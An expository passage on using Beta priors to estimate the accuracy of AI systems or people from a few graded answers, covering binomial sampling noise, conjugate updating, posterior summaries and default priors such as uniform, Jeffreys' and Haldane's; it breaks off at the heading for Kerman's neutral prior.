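# Beta priors and posterior-mean estimates of accuracy from few graded answers

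## Estimating accuracy from a few graded answers

A Beta prior is a probability distribution describing what someone expects a success rate to be before seeing any results. Combining it with a count of successes and failures gives an estimate of the rate, and the method matters most when the count is small. Here the rate is accuracy, the probability that a system or person answers a given kind of question correctly.

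Suppose a system answers three questions and a grader marks all three correct. Its score is 100%, but that is weak evidence that it never makes mistakes, since a system that is right only half the time would still get all three correct in one attempt out of eight. The three correct answers are still some evidence of skill. The accuracy we assign to the system depends on how strong that evidence is and on which accuracies were plausible before grading.

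### The binomial model

Let p be the system's unknown true accuracy. The grader marks n answers and finds s of them correct. The raw proportion is s/n, in this case 3/3 = 1.

The usual model treats each answer as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability p. This requires p to be the same for each answer, which holds even when questions differ in difficulty, as long as the evaluator picks them at random from a large pool. Each pick then has the same chance p of being answered correctly, where p is the average accuracy over the pool. An evaluator who starts with the easy questions breaks this assumption. The model also requires answers to be independent, meaning that for a given p, getting one question right does not change the chance of getting the next one right. Several questions about the same passage can easily violate this.

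Under these assumptions the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly s correct answers out of n is

P(s) = C(n, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

where C(n, s) is the number of orders in which s correct and n − s wrong answers can occur. Take p = 0.8 and four correct answers out of five. Any one order, such as four correct answers followed by a wrong one, has probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.082. The wrong answer can fall in any of five places, so the total is about 0.41.

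### How noisy the raw proportion is

If many evaluators each graded a fresh sample of n answers, their raw proportions would average out to p. Any single one of them could land far away. The standard error measures the typical distance: it is the standard deviation of s/n over repeated samples. An answer scored 1 or 0 has variance p(1 − p), and the mean of n independent answers has a variance n times smaller, so

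standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a system with p = 0.8, the results are as follows.

| Answers graded (n) | Standard error | Chance that s/n misses p by 10 points or more | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 59% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 40% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.7% | about 2 in 10 billion |

A system that is 80% accurate has about a 33% chance of answering five out of five questions correctly (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328) and a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right. A system that is 60% accurate also gets a perfect score about 8% of the time, so a perfect score on five questions is only weak evidence that a system is the better of the two. Grading more answers reduces the uncertainty slowly. The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of graded answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

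The formula contains p, which the evaluator is trying to find out, so people usually substitute s/n. After three correct answers out of three, this gives √(1 × 0/3) = 0, as if the score had no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects to this substitution when test sets are small. On a 20-question test of how well language models use software tools, the paper found that error bars from the standard formula sometimes shrank to a single point and sometimes extended below 0% or above 100%.

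### Why samples are small

Grading a few hundred more answers would remove most of the noise. Often nobody can afford to, or the questions do not exist.

Expert labour is the main cost. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million, or roughly $4,000 per contract. Mathematical proofs pose a similar problem, because a grader has to follow the whole argument rather than compare a final answer with a key. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes the scoring of proofs as a bottleneck for tests of mathematical reasoning. It also reports that an AI grader need not be a strong model when it has a reference solution and only has to give a pass or fail verdict.

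Even when grading is cheap, many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) have few questions to grade. Bowyer and colleagues list several examples, including AIME, with 15 competition problems, and MLE-Bench, with 75 machine-learning contests. LiveBench averages about 55 questions per task. Larger benchmarks have the same problem when someone wants a result for one topic. FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

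A large number of graded answers can also come from a small number of questions. *QED-Nano* (2026) uses 438 human-graded proofs from the MathArena project, but these cover only 22 problems, so a system that tried each problem once would have 22 graded answers. The agent in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) passed 17 of 27 web-search questions (63%) in a single run. An analysis using repeated runs gave an estimate closer to 54%.

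In *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, AIMS points to companies, hospitals and schools that must judge whether an AI system suits their needs "with limited evaluation resources". Entrants in its competition predict whether a system will answer questions correctly, and the organisers score those predictions after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 graded answers.

When graded answers are this scarce, other information can be as useful as the answers. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, tested this on data from the competition and elsewhere. They gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, some public facts about it and a few sample questions, and asked it to guess the system's accuracy. On 277 pairings of a system with a benchmark, the guess was about as accurate as an estimate from four of the system's graded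 answers. On 400 newer pairings, it was as accurate as an estimate from eight. The figure of four is rough, with a 90% interval from 0 to 10 answers, but even the middle of that range is more than the three answers in the opening example.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics can combine outside information with graded answers. Before grading, someone chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the accuracy p. The prior might give most of its probability to accuracies near 0.8 because similar systems have scored about that well.

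The likelihood is the probability of the observed result for each possible value of p. For three correct answers out of three it is p³, which is 0.125 at p = 0.5, 0.51 at p = 0.8, 0.73 at p = 0.9 and a maximum of 1 at p = 1. In general the likelihood is highest at p = s/n, which is why statisticians also call the raw proportion the maximum-likelihood estimate. A perfect system would produce three correct answers out of three more reliably than any other system, but this does not make perfect accuracy probable.

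The posterior, the distribution over p after grading, is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the total probability is 1. Suppose that only two accuracies are possible, 0.5 and 0.9, and that they seem equally likely before grading. The probability of three correct answers out of three is 0.125 if the accuracy is 0.5 and 0.729 if it is 0.9. The posterior probability of 0.9 is therefore 0.729/(0.125 + 0.729), or 85%. Now suppose that nine out of ten systems of this type have an accuracy of 0.5. The weights become 0.9 × 0.125 and 0.1 × 0.729, and the posterior probability of 0.9 drops to 39%. For the same three correct answers, the posterior mean, which is the average of p under the posterior, is 0.84 with the first prior and 0.66 with the second.

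Reasoning from results to the probability that produced them goes back to the English clergyman Thomas Bayes. His friend Richard Price published the work in 1763, after Bayes's death. *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* describes a level square table. Someone throws a ball onto it and draws a line through the point where it stops, then throws a second ball n times and counts how often it stops on one particular side of the line. The problem is to infer the line's position from the count alone. Since the first ball is equally likely to stop anywhere, every value of p is equally likely in advance. Statisticians now call this assumption a uniform prior.

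Price added an appendix of worked cases, including the three-out-of-three example. He calculated that if an event about which we know nothing has happened three times without fail, the odds are fifteen to one that its probability is more than one half. The system with three correct answers therefore has a 94% probability of being more than 50% accurate. Price also warned that the ratio of successes to failures is a good guide to the underlying chances when both numbers are large, but "we shall be greatly deceived if we judge in this manner" when either is small.

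Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's memoir the first widely read presentation of the approach. Laplace's contemporary Condorcet, in *Sur les probabilités*, credited Bayes and Price with the principles and Laplace with developing and applying them. For example, Laplace applied them to births in Paris and put the odds at 259 to 1 that girls would not outnumber boys in the following year.

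### The Beta family

The uniform prior is one member of a larger family, the Beta distributions. Two positive numbers, a and b, fix the shape of each member. They are the hyperparameters of the prior, so called to keep them apart from p, the quantity under study. The density of Beta(a, b) at p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Raising a moves probability toward high accuracies, and raising b moves it toward low ones.

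When a and b both equal 1, the exponents are zero and the density is flat, so Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior. Beta(1/2, 1/2), known as Jeffreys' prior, is U-shaped, low in the middle and rising steeply toward 0 and 1. It puts 41% of its probability on accuracies below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% for the uniform prior. Statisticians disagree about which is the better default.

Beta(8, 2) suits someone who expects a fairly strong system. Its density peaks at 0.875 and has a long left tail, with only 2% of its probability below 0.5. Beta(2, 8) is the mirror image, with a peak at 0.125, and suits someone who expects the system to fail most of the time.

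The same priors are easier to interpret in terms of their mean and strength. The prior mean, m = a/(a + b), is the accuracy the evaluator expects before grading anything. The prior strength, k = a + b, is the number of graded answers the prior counts for in the posterior mean. Solving for the hyperparameters gives a = mk and b = (1 − m)k.

Beta(8, 2) has mean m = 0.8 and strength k = 10. Beta(80, 20) has the same mean but a strength of 100, so it is much narrower. The standard deviation of a Beta prior is √(m(1 − m)/(k + 1)), which is 0.12 for Beta(8, 2) and 0.04 for Beta(80, 20). The uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior both have a mean of 0.5, with strengths of 2 and 1 respectively.

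Entrants in the AIMS competition chose weak priors of this kind. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took m from public results on other benchmarks and fixed k at 2. Shan and colleagues moved the language model's guess a quarter of the way toward 0.5, then gave it the weight of four answers.

Real accuracies need not follow a Beta distribution. Agresti (2006), in *Bayesian Inference for Categorical Data Analysis*, describes an alternative that places a bell curve on the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The Beta family is attractive largely because it simplifies the mathematics. Its density has the same form as the binomial likelihood, a power of p times a power of 1 − p, so multiplying the two adds the exponents and the posterior is another Beta distribution. A prior with this property is called a "conjugate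 prior", a term from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000), a reissue of a 1960s book. Without conjugacy, an evaluator generally has to compute the posterior by numerical integration.

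## How a Beta prior changes the estimate

Suppose a system answers four of five graded questions correctly, a raw proportion of 0.80. With a Beta prior, the posterior can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### The update

The factor C(n, s) in the binomial likelihood is the same for every p, so it disappears when we rescale the posterior, and we can drop it now. Multiplying the rest of the likelihood by the density of Beta(a, b) gives

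p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s) × p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Adding the exponents of p, and then those of 1 − p, turns this into

p^(a + s − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − s − 1)

This has the form of a Beta density, so the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + n − s). The evaluator adds the number of correct answers to a and the number of wrong answers to b.

The mean of any Beta distribution is its first hyperparameter divided by the sum of the two, so

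posterior mean = (s + a)/(n + a + b)

With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), four correct answers and one wrong answer give a Beta(5, 2) posterior, whose mean is 5/7, or 0.714. Jeffreys' prior gives Beta(4.5, 1.5), whose mean is 0.75.

### The estimate as a weighted average

Writing the prior in terms of its mean m and strength k makes the effect easier to see. Since a = mk and a + b = k, the posterior mean is (s + mk)/(n + k), which we can split into two parts:

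posterior mean = [n/(n + k)] × (s/n) + [k/(n + k)] × m

The estimate is a weighted average of the raw proportion, with weight n/(n + k), and the prior mean, with weight k/(n + k). It therefore lies between the two, and the weights are equal when n = k. For four correct answers out of five with the uniform prior, the weights are 5/7 and 2/7, and 5/7 × 0.8 + 2/7 × 0.5 is again 0.714.

In this formula the prior has the same effect as k extra graded answers, of which a were correct. Mira, in *Bayesian Statistics*, calls them imaginary observations, and *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) calls their number the "prior effective sample size". The extra answers can be fractional. For example, Jeffreys' prior adds half a correct answer and half a wrong one.

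The table shows the posterior mean for four priors when the score stays at 80% and the number of graded answers grows.

| Prior | Prior mean (m) | Prior strength (k) | 4 of 5 | 40 of 50 | 400 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.714 | 0.788 | 0.799 |
| Jeffreys', Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.794 | 0.799 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.8 | 10 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.2 | 10 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.788 |

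After five graded answers, the estimates of an evaluator who expected a strong system and one who expected a weak system differ by 40 percentage points, because each prior counts as much as ten answers, twice the number graded. The gap falls to 10 points after 50 answers and about 1 point after 500. The estimate under Beta(8, 2) stays at 80% because the score happens to equal the prior mean, although the evaluator becomes more certain of it.

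For two priors of equal strength k, the estimates after n graded answers differ by k/(n + k) times the difference between the prior means. Ergun and colleagues, who set k at 2 for the AIMS competition, use this to calculate how much a badly chosen prior mean could affect the estimate. After 31 graded answers the prior has 2/33 of the weight, about 6%, so moving its mean from 0.1 to 0.9 shifts the estimate by less than 5 percentage points. They also replayed the method on 79 system-benchmark pairs and measured its predictions by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. With prior means ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, the Brier scores after 31 answers were all between 0.174 and 0.176.

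A strong prior takes much more data to outweigh. Mira describes a drunk person who claims to predict coin flips and gets ten out of ten right. A sceptic might start from Beta(138, 138), which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The ten correct predictions raise the estimate only to 0.517. The update formula takes the prior as given, so it can't be used to decide whether 276 imaginary flips is the right amount of scepticism.

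### Grading one answer at a time

An evaluator can update the estimate after each grade by using the current posterior as the prior for the next answer. A correct answer adds 1 to the first hyperparameter and a wrong answer adds 1 to the second, so the order of the answers does not affect the final posterior.

Suppose the third of the five answers was wrong. Starting from the uniform prior, the distribution goes from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 1), Beta(3, 1), Beta(3, 2), Beta(4, 2) and finally Beta(5, 2). The estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.75, 0.60, 0.67 and 0.714. If the wrong answer had come first, the intermediate values would have been different, but the distribution would still have ended at Beta(5, 2), with an estimate of 0.714.

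Each step follows a simple rule. If μ is the posterior mean after n answers, the next answer changes it to

μ + (outcome − μ)/(n + k + 1)

where the outcome is 1 or 0. After two correct answers, for example, μ is 0.75 and n + k is 4, so a wrong answer lowers the estimate by 0.75/5, to 0.60. The same wrong answer would matter less later on, because the denominator grows with every grade.

Batches work in the same way. In another of Mira's examples, a woman claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She is right about ten cups out of ten, then four of the next five. A uniform prior gives 0.917 after the first batch and 15/17, or 0.882, after the second, exactly what 14 out of 15 would give in a single batch. This holds only if p is the same in both batches, so adding up the counts is a mistake if a developer updates the system between two rounds of grading.

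### The probability that the next answer is correct

The posterior mean is also the probability that the next answer is correct, provided that its question comes from the same pool. If we knew p, that probability would be p. Since we don't, we average p over the posterior, which gives the posterior mean. After four correct answers out of five with a uniform prior, the next answer has a 71.4% chance of being correct.

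*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) illustrates this with the Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of white and black balls, then puts it back with another ball of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely next time. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, four white draws and one black draw leave five white balls out of seven. The chance of drawing white next is then 5/7, the same as the posterior mean.

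As the draws continue, the share of white balls approaches a limit that varies from run to run and has a Beta(1, 1) distribution. A person who saw only the sequence of colours could not tell the urn from a system whose fixed accuracy p was drawn at random from the uniform prior. The urn's probability of white changes with each draw, whereas p stays the same and only the evaluator's information about it changes.

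### How uncertain the estimate is

The variance of the posterior measures how much uncertainty about p remains. With μ as the posterior mean,

posterior variance = μ(1 − μ)/(n + k + 1)

With a uniform prior and four correct answers out of five, the posterior variance is 0.204/8 = 0.026, which gives a standard deviation of 0.16. With a Beta(8, 2) prior, the standard deviation is 0.12 before grading and 0.10 after the same five answers. If the score stays at 80%, it falls to 0.05 after 50 answers and 0.02 after 500.

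One more graded answer can make an evaluator less certain. If the prior is Beta(8, 2) and the first answer is wrong, the standard deviation rises from 0.121 to 0.129, because the mean drops from 0.80 to 0.73, closer to 0.5, where μ(1 − μ) is largest. A correct first answer would lower the standard deviation to 0.111. Ergun and colleagues show that the variance falls on average if we weight the two outcomes by their prior probabilities. The average variance after one more answer is (n + k)/(n + k + 1) times the current variance, or 10/11 of it in this case.

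Uncertainty about p is only a small part of the uncertainty about the next answer. That answer is either 1 or 0, and its variance is μ(1 − μ), which is n + k + 1 times the posterior variance of p. After four correct answers out of five with a uniform prior, uncertainty about p accounts for one eighth of this variance. The other seven eighths would remain, on average, even if we knew p exactly, because a system with an accuracy of 0.7 still gets some questions wrong.

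### Mean, median and mode

Like the mean, the median and mode each summarize a posterior in one number. The median splits the posterior probability in half, and the mode is the value of p where the density peaks. When both posterior hyperparameters are greater than 1, the mode is (s + a − 1)/(n + k − 2). For four correct answers out of five, the three compare as follows.

| Prior | Mean | Median | Mode |
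|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.714 | 0.736 | 0.800 |
| Jeffreys' | 0.750 | 0.779 | 0.875 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.800 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.400 | 0.395 | 0.385 |

Under the uniform prior, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood, so its mode is the raw proportion. With Jeffreys' prior, the mode is higher than the raw proportion, because that prior rises steeply toward 1. A report of a "Bayesian estimate" therefore needs to name the posterior summary it uses as well as the prior. Describing k as a number of extra answers is also correct only for the mean. In the formula for the mode, the prior counts as k − 2 answers.

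Which summary to report depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose the cost is the squared distance between the estimate q and the true accuracy p. Its average over the posterior is

(q − μ)² + posterior variance

The second term does not depend on q, so the best choice is q = μ, the posterior mean. If error is measured by the distance |q − p|, the median is best. The mode is best when an estimate counts as a success only if it falls within a small distance of p and all misses are equally bad, in the limit as that distance shrinks to zero. This criterion rarely suits accuracy estimates, because an estimate of 0.79 is nearly as useful as a perfect one when the true accuracy is 0.80.

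The case for the mean is strongest when the estimate will be used as a forecast. If the next answer has probability μ of being correct, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of μ(1 − μ) + (q − μ)², which is again lowest at q = μ. An entrant in a contest scored this way should therefore submit the posterior mean, as Ergun and colleagues did. The median has the advantage of not depending on the scale. The median of the odds, p/(1 − p), equals the odds at the median of p, whereas the mean of the odds is larger than the odds at the mean of p.

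### Why the weighted average implies a Beta prior

In the weighted-average formula, for a given n, each additional correct answer raises the estimate by the same amount, 1/(n + k), so the posterior mean is a linear function of the score. Most priors do not give equal steps. For example, with the earlier prior, where accuracy is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the posterior mean after two graded answers is 0.52 with none correct, 0.61 with one correct and 0.81 with both correct. The second correct answer raises the estimate by more than twice as much as the first.

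Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, proved that, under mild conditions, the standard conjugate prior for an exponential family gives a posterior mean that is a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean. Exponential families are a broad class of distributions that includes the binomial, the normal and the Poisson. Diaconis and Ylvisaker also proved converses. In the binomial case, if the posterior mean is linear in the number correct for every sample size n, and the prior does not put all its probability on a single value of p, then the prior must be a Beta distribution.

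Linearity implies a Beta prior only if it holds for every sample size. With one graded answer there are only two possible scores, and a straight line passes through any two points, so the posterior mean is linear at n = 1 whatever the prior. Linearity at a fixed n constrains only the first n + 1 moments of the prior (the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^(n + 1)), and other distributions can share those with a Beta.

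The result also gives a better reason to single out the Beta family than conjugacy alone. Diaconis and Ylvisaker point out that if we multiply every Beta density by the same positive, bounded function of p and rescale, the new family is still closed under updating but loses the linear posterior mean. An evaluator who reports a linear function of the score at every sample size, and wants it to be a posterior mean, has therefore implicitly chosen a Beta prior. Actuaries have used such linear rules since 1920, under the name of credibility theory.

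With a Beta prior, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the raw proportion, so it shrinks toward the prior mean, but other priors need not have this effect. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) gives the example of a thumbtack that is probably weighted heavily toward one side, though nobody knows which. Its prior is a mixture of 40% Beta(20, 1), 40% Beta(1, 20) and 20% Beta(2, 2). An evaluator might hold the same prior about a system that has either mastered a type of question or can hardly do it. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) explains that we update each component in the usual way and then reweight the components by how well each predicted the result. After four correct answers out of five, the component for a weak system has almost no weight, and the component for a strong one has 65%. The prior mean was 0.5, the raw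 proportion is 0.80 and the posterior mean is 0.83, so the estimate is farther from the prior mean than the raw proportion is.

### Partial credit

Some graders use more than two possible marks. Suppose an answer can be wrong, partly correct or fully correct, for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The system then has three unknown probabilities, one per category, which add up to 1. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to this case, with one hyperparameter for each category. The update still adds the number of answers in each category to that category's hyperparameter. Diaconis and Ylvisaker's result also applies here, and the Dirichlet is the only family of priors that gives linear posterior means.

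Suppose one of five answers is wrong, one is partly correct and three are fully correct, for a raw average of 0.70. A Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) prior, which treats all combinations of the three probabilities as equally likely, gives a Dirichlet(2, 2, 4) posterior. The expected score is (2 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 1)/8 = 0.625. This is again a weighted average, here of the raw 0.70 and a prior mean of 0.5, with a prior strength of 3.

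In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) use this rule to evaluate language models. They run a model several times on each question, update a Dirichlet prior for that question, and average the expected scores over all questions. The method gives exact formulas for the mean and variance under any scoring weights, and right-or-wrong grading is the case with two categories.

A uniform Dirichlet prior becomes stronger as the rubric becomes finer, because each category adds 1 to the prior strength. A scale from 0 to 10 has eleven categories, so after five graded answers the prior has 11/16 of the weight, compared with 2/7 for right-or-wrong grading. An evaluator who wants the prior to count as only two answers can set each hyperparameter to 2/11 instead.

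## Choosing a prior without earlier data

An evaluator with no results from similar systems still has to choose a and b, and statisticians have proposed several default priors for this. The four below all set a equal to b, so they favour neither correct nor wrong answers and differ only in their strength k. The last three columns show the posterior mean for three scores.

| Prior | a and b | Prior strength (k) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
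|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane's | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| Kerman's neutral prior | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.235 | 0.588 | 0.875 |
| Jeffreys' | 1/2 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.583 | 0.864 |
| Uniform | 1 | 2 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.833 |

The choice of prior matters most when the score is far from one half. The estimates are within 3 percentage points of each other for three correct answers out of five, but differ by almost 9 points for one out of five.

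### The uniform prior

The simplest argument for Beta(1, 1) is that someone with no reason to favour one accuracy over another should treat them all alike. Laplace based his definition of probability on this idea. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, he counted the cases that we are "equally undecided about" and took the fraction in which the event happens. A uniform prior applies the same reasoning to a continuous range of accuracies.

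Bayes may have had a better argument for the uniform prior, one that starts from the number of successes. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, follow Stigler in reading him this way. Suppose that before grading n answers, we consider every score from 0 to n equally likely, so each has probability 1/(n + 1). If this holds for every n, the prior on the accuracy p must be uniform. The probability that all n answers are correct is the average of p^n over the prior, so this average must equal 1/(n + 1) for every n. Only the uniform distribution has those averages.

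A prior over the accuracy p implies a forecast of the score, which an evaluator can observe and may have opinions about. For five questions, the uniform prior gives each of the six possible scores a probability of 17%. Jeffreys' prior gives 25% to a perfect score and only 12% to three out of five. An evaluator who can't decide between the two densities over p might find it easier to choose between these forecasts.

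The best-known objection is that a prior that is uniform in p is not uniform on other scales. Suppose a user needs two correct answers in a row, which happens with probability p². If ignorance of p justifies a uniform prior on p, then ignorance of p² should justify a uniform prior on p². But a uniform prior on p² is equivalent to Beta(2, 1) on p, which has a mean of 2/3. After four correct answers out of five, it gives an estimate of 0.75, compared with 0.714 from a uniform prior on p.

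R. A. Fisher made this objection in 1922, using an angle θ defined by sin θ = 2p − 1. The angle describes a system's accuracy as completely as p does, but a uniform prior on θ gives a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior on p instead of a uniform one. Jeffreys' general rule produced the same Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior in 1946.

The estimate from a uniform prior also depends on how answers are categorised. Suppose the grader splits wrong answers into "wrong" and "no answer". A uniform prior over the three categories lowers the prior mean for "correct" from 1/2 to 1/3, and the estimate after four correct answers out of five falls from 0.714 to 0.625, even though the system's answers are the same. Kass and Wasserman do not think this matters much in practice, because scientists can usually judge what level of detail is sensible. Someone who only wants to know how often a system is right has a good reason to use two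 categories. The problem of scale is harder to dismiss this way, since p, p² and the odds can all be sensible quantities to estimate.

By the late nineteenth century, the appeal to ignorance had come under heavy criticism. Zabell (1984), in *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*, recounts that some of its defenders, including the economist Edgeworth and the statistician Pearson, argued instead from experience that background knowledge often supports a roughly uniform prior. This defence is more modest, but it can fail. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing gets 25% right, yet a uniform prior puts a quarter of its probability below that level, which is hard to justify. Experience can also support other priors, and in the same period the actuary G. F. Hardy and the mathematician W. A. Whitworth proposed the Beta family to represent them.

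### Jeffreys' prior

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, looked for a rule that would give the same answer on every scale. His rule uses the Fisher information, which measures how much a sample can be expected to reveal about p. It is the average, over all possible results, of the negative second derivative of the log-likelihood. For n graded answers, leaving out a constant,

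log-likelihood = s log p + (n − s) log(1 − p)

negative second derivative = s/p² + (n − s)/(1 − p)²

The average value of s is np. Substituting it gives

Fisher information = n/p + n/(1 − p) = n/[p(1 − p)]

Jeffreys' rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which is n/(p(1 − p)) for n independent answers, each correct with probability p. The constant n drops out, leaving p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2), which is the density of Beta(1/2, 1/2) up to a normalizing constant.

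The square root of the Fisher information is also 1 divided by the standard error of s/n, so Jeffreys' prior has a higher density where the data give a more precise estimate of p. With 100 graded answers, the standard error is 0.05 for a system with p = 0.5 and 0.03 for one with p = 0.9. Jeffreys' prior gives about the same probability to an interval of width 0.05 around 0.5 as to one of width 0.03 around 0.9. It is uniform if the distance between two accuracies is measured by how easily the data can distinguish them.

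To see the invariance, take an evaluator who prefers to work with the odds, o = p/(1 − p). Since p = o/(1 + o), a small change in o changes p by 1/(1 + o)² times as much. The Fisher information for o is the information for p multiplied by the square of that factor:

n(1 + o)²/o × 1/(1 + o)⁴ = n/[o(1 + o)²]

An evaluator who works with the odds, o = p/(1 − p), and takes the square root of their Fisher information gets a prior density proportional to 1/[√o × (1 + o)]. Another evaluator who starts from Beta(1/2, 1/2) on p and converts it to the odds scale gets the same density, so the two will agree after any set of graded answers. A rule of always using a flat density lacks this property. A flat density on p becomes 1/(1 + o)² on the odds scale, whereas a flat density on the odds has infinite total area and is not a probability distribution.

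Using Jeffreys' prior still involves assumptions about accuracy, even though the prior is invariant. If we write p = sin²φ, the prior is uniform in the angle φ between 0° and 90°. Accuracies below 0.1 correspond to angles below 18.4°, which is 20.5% of the range, and accuracies above 0.9 take up another 20.5%, for the total of 41% mentioned earlier. Such a prior may suit a narrow topic that a system has either learned or not. It suits a benchmark less well if the designers chose questions that current systems get right about half the time.

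Kass and Wasserman survey many other rules and find that several give Jeffreys' prior or something close to it. For example, Bernardo's rule chooses the prior that maximizes the information expected from a large experiment, which is Jeffreys' prior in regular one-parameter problems such as this one. Welch and Peers showed that Jeffreys' prior gives one-sided intervals whose coverage is close to the stated level. Zellner's rule is an exception, giving a density proportional to p^p × (1 − p)^(1 − p), which is outside the Beta family and only twice as high at 0 and 1 as at 1/2.

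Jeffreys became less insistent that there was one correct prior. In 1931 he wrote that anyone who assigned a different probability on the same data was "simply wrong". By 1955 he was comparing the choice of a prior to the choice of units of measurement, which scientists could settle by international agreement. He also did not always use his own rule, and chose a flat prior for testing a hypothesis about a binomial probability.

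### Dependence on the stopping rule

The Fisher information is an average over results that could have occurred, so it depends on when the evaluator planned to stop. The derivation above assumes a fixed number of answers. Suppose instead that the evaluator keeps grading until the system has made f errors. The number of errors is then fixed, and the average number of correct answers is fp/(1 − p). The Fisher information becomes

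f/[p(1 − p)] + f/(1 − p)² = f/[p(1 − p)²]

Its square root is proportional to p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1), so Jeffreys' rule now gives Beta(1/2, 0).

Suppose a system gets four answers right and the fifth wrong. If the evaluator had planned to grade five answers, the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior is 4.5/6 = 0.75. If the evaluator had planned to stop at the first error, it is 4.5/5.5 = 0.82. The answers are the same in both cases, and the likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. The Jeffreys prior therefore violates the likelihood principle, under which two experiments with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions. It also seems odd that an opinion about a system's accuracy should depend on when the evaluator planned to stop grading.

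Kass and Wasserman point out that, as a further consequence, the order of the data can matter. Suppose an evaluator grades a batch of five answers, four of them correct, and grades another batch until the first error, which comes after two correct answers. The total is six correct and two wrong. If the five-answer batch comes first, the prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2) and the final estimate is 6.5/9 = 0.72. If the other batch comes first, the prior is Beta(1/2, 0) and the estimate is 6.5/8.5 = 0.76. The order would make no difference if the evaluator used the same prior in both cases.

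The choice of a stopping rule may itself carry information, since someone who decides to wait for an error presumably expects one to turn up. This would justify a prior based on what the evaluator actually expects, but there is no reason that prior should be Beta(1/2, 0).

Another reply is that many statistical methods depend on the stopping rule. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) gives the example of eight successes in ten trials. A success rate of one half would produce a result at least that good 5.5% of the time if the plan was to run ten trials, and 2.0% of the time if the plan was to stop at the second failure. A statistician who accepts this dependence in significance tests has little reason to object to it in a prior, though a Bayesian who values the likelihood principle will not be persuaded.

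The most practical reply is to use Beta(1/2, 1/2) by convention, whatever the stopping rule. This restores the likelihood principle but gives up Jeffreys' rule, which justified the prior. The issue hardly matters in larger samples. After 40 correct answers out of 50, the two versions of Jeffreys' prior give posterior means of 0.794 and 0.802.

### Haldane's prior

Making the prior ever weaker leads to Beta(0, 0), named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Its posterior mean is the raw proportion of correct answers. The prior density is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], which is flat in the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. The area under this density is infinite, so the prior is "improper" and does not describe anyone's beliefs before grading. The posterior is an ordinary Beta distribution once there is at least one correct and one wrong answer.

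Novick and Hall looked for a Beta prior that is improper but becomes proper after the smallest sample that could reasonably be enough, and they arrived at Haldane's prior, Beta(0, 0). In its favor, Bernard also notes that it satisfies the likelihood principle and that splitting a category in two does not change the estimates for the others. When any of the other three priors in the table is extended to more categories, such a split does change those estimates.

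He objects that Haldane's prior is "too data-glued". After a single correct answer, it implies that the system is certain to be right every time. Beta(0.01, 0.01), a proper prior close to Haldane's, shows why this happens. It puts more than 95% of its probability within 1 percentage point of 0 or 1, so one correct answer raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.99. For this reason, results that are all correct or all wrong need separate treatment.

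If the raw proportion is read as a posterior mean, it corresponds to a prior belief that the system is almost always right or almost always wrong. Few evaluators would agree with that belief if asked, but people sometimes report the raw proportion to avoid choosing a prior.

### Kerman's neutral prior

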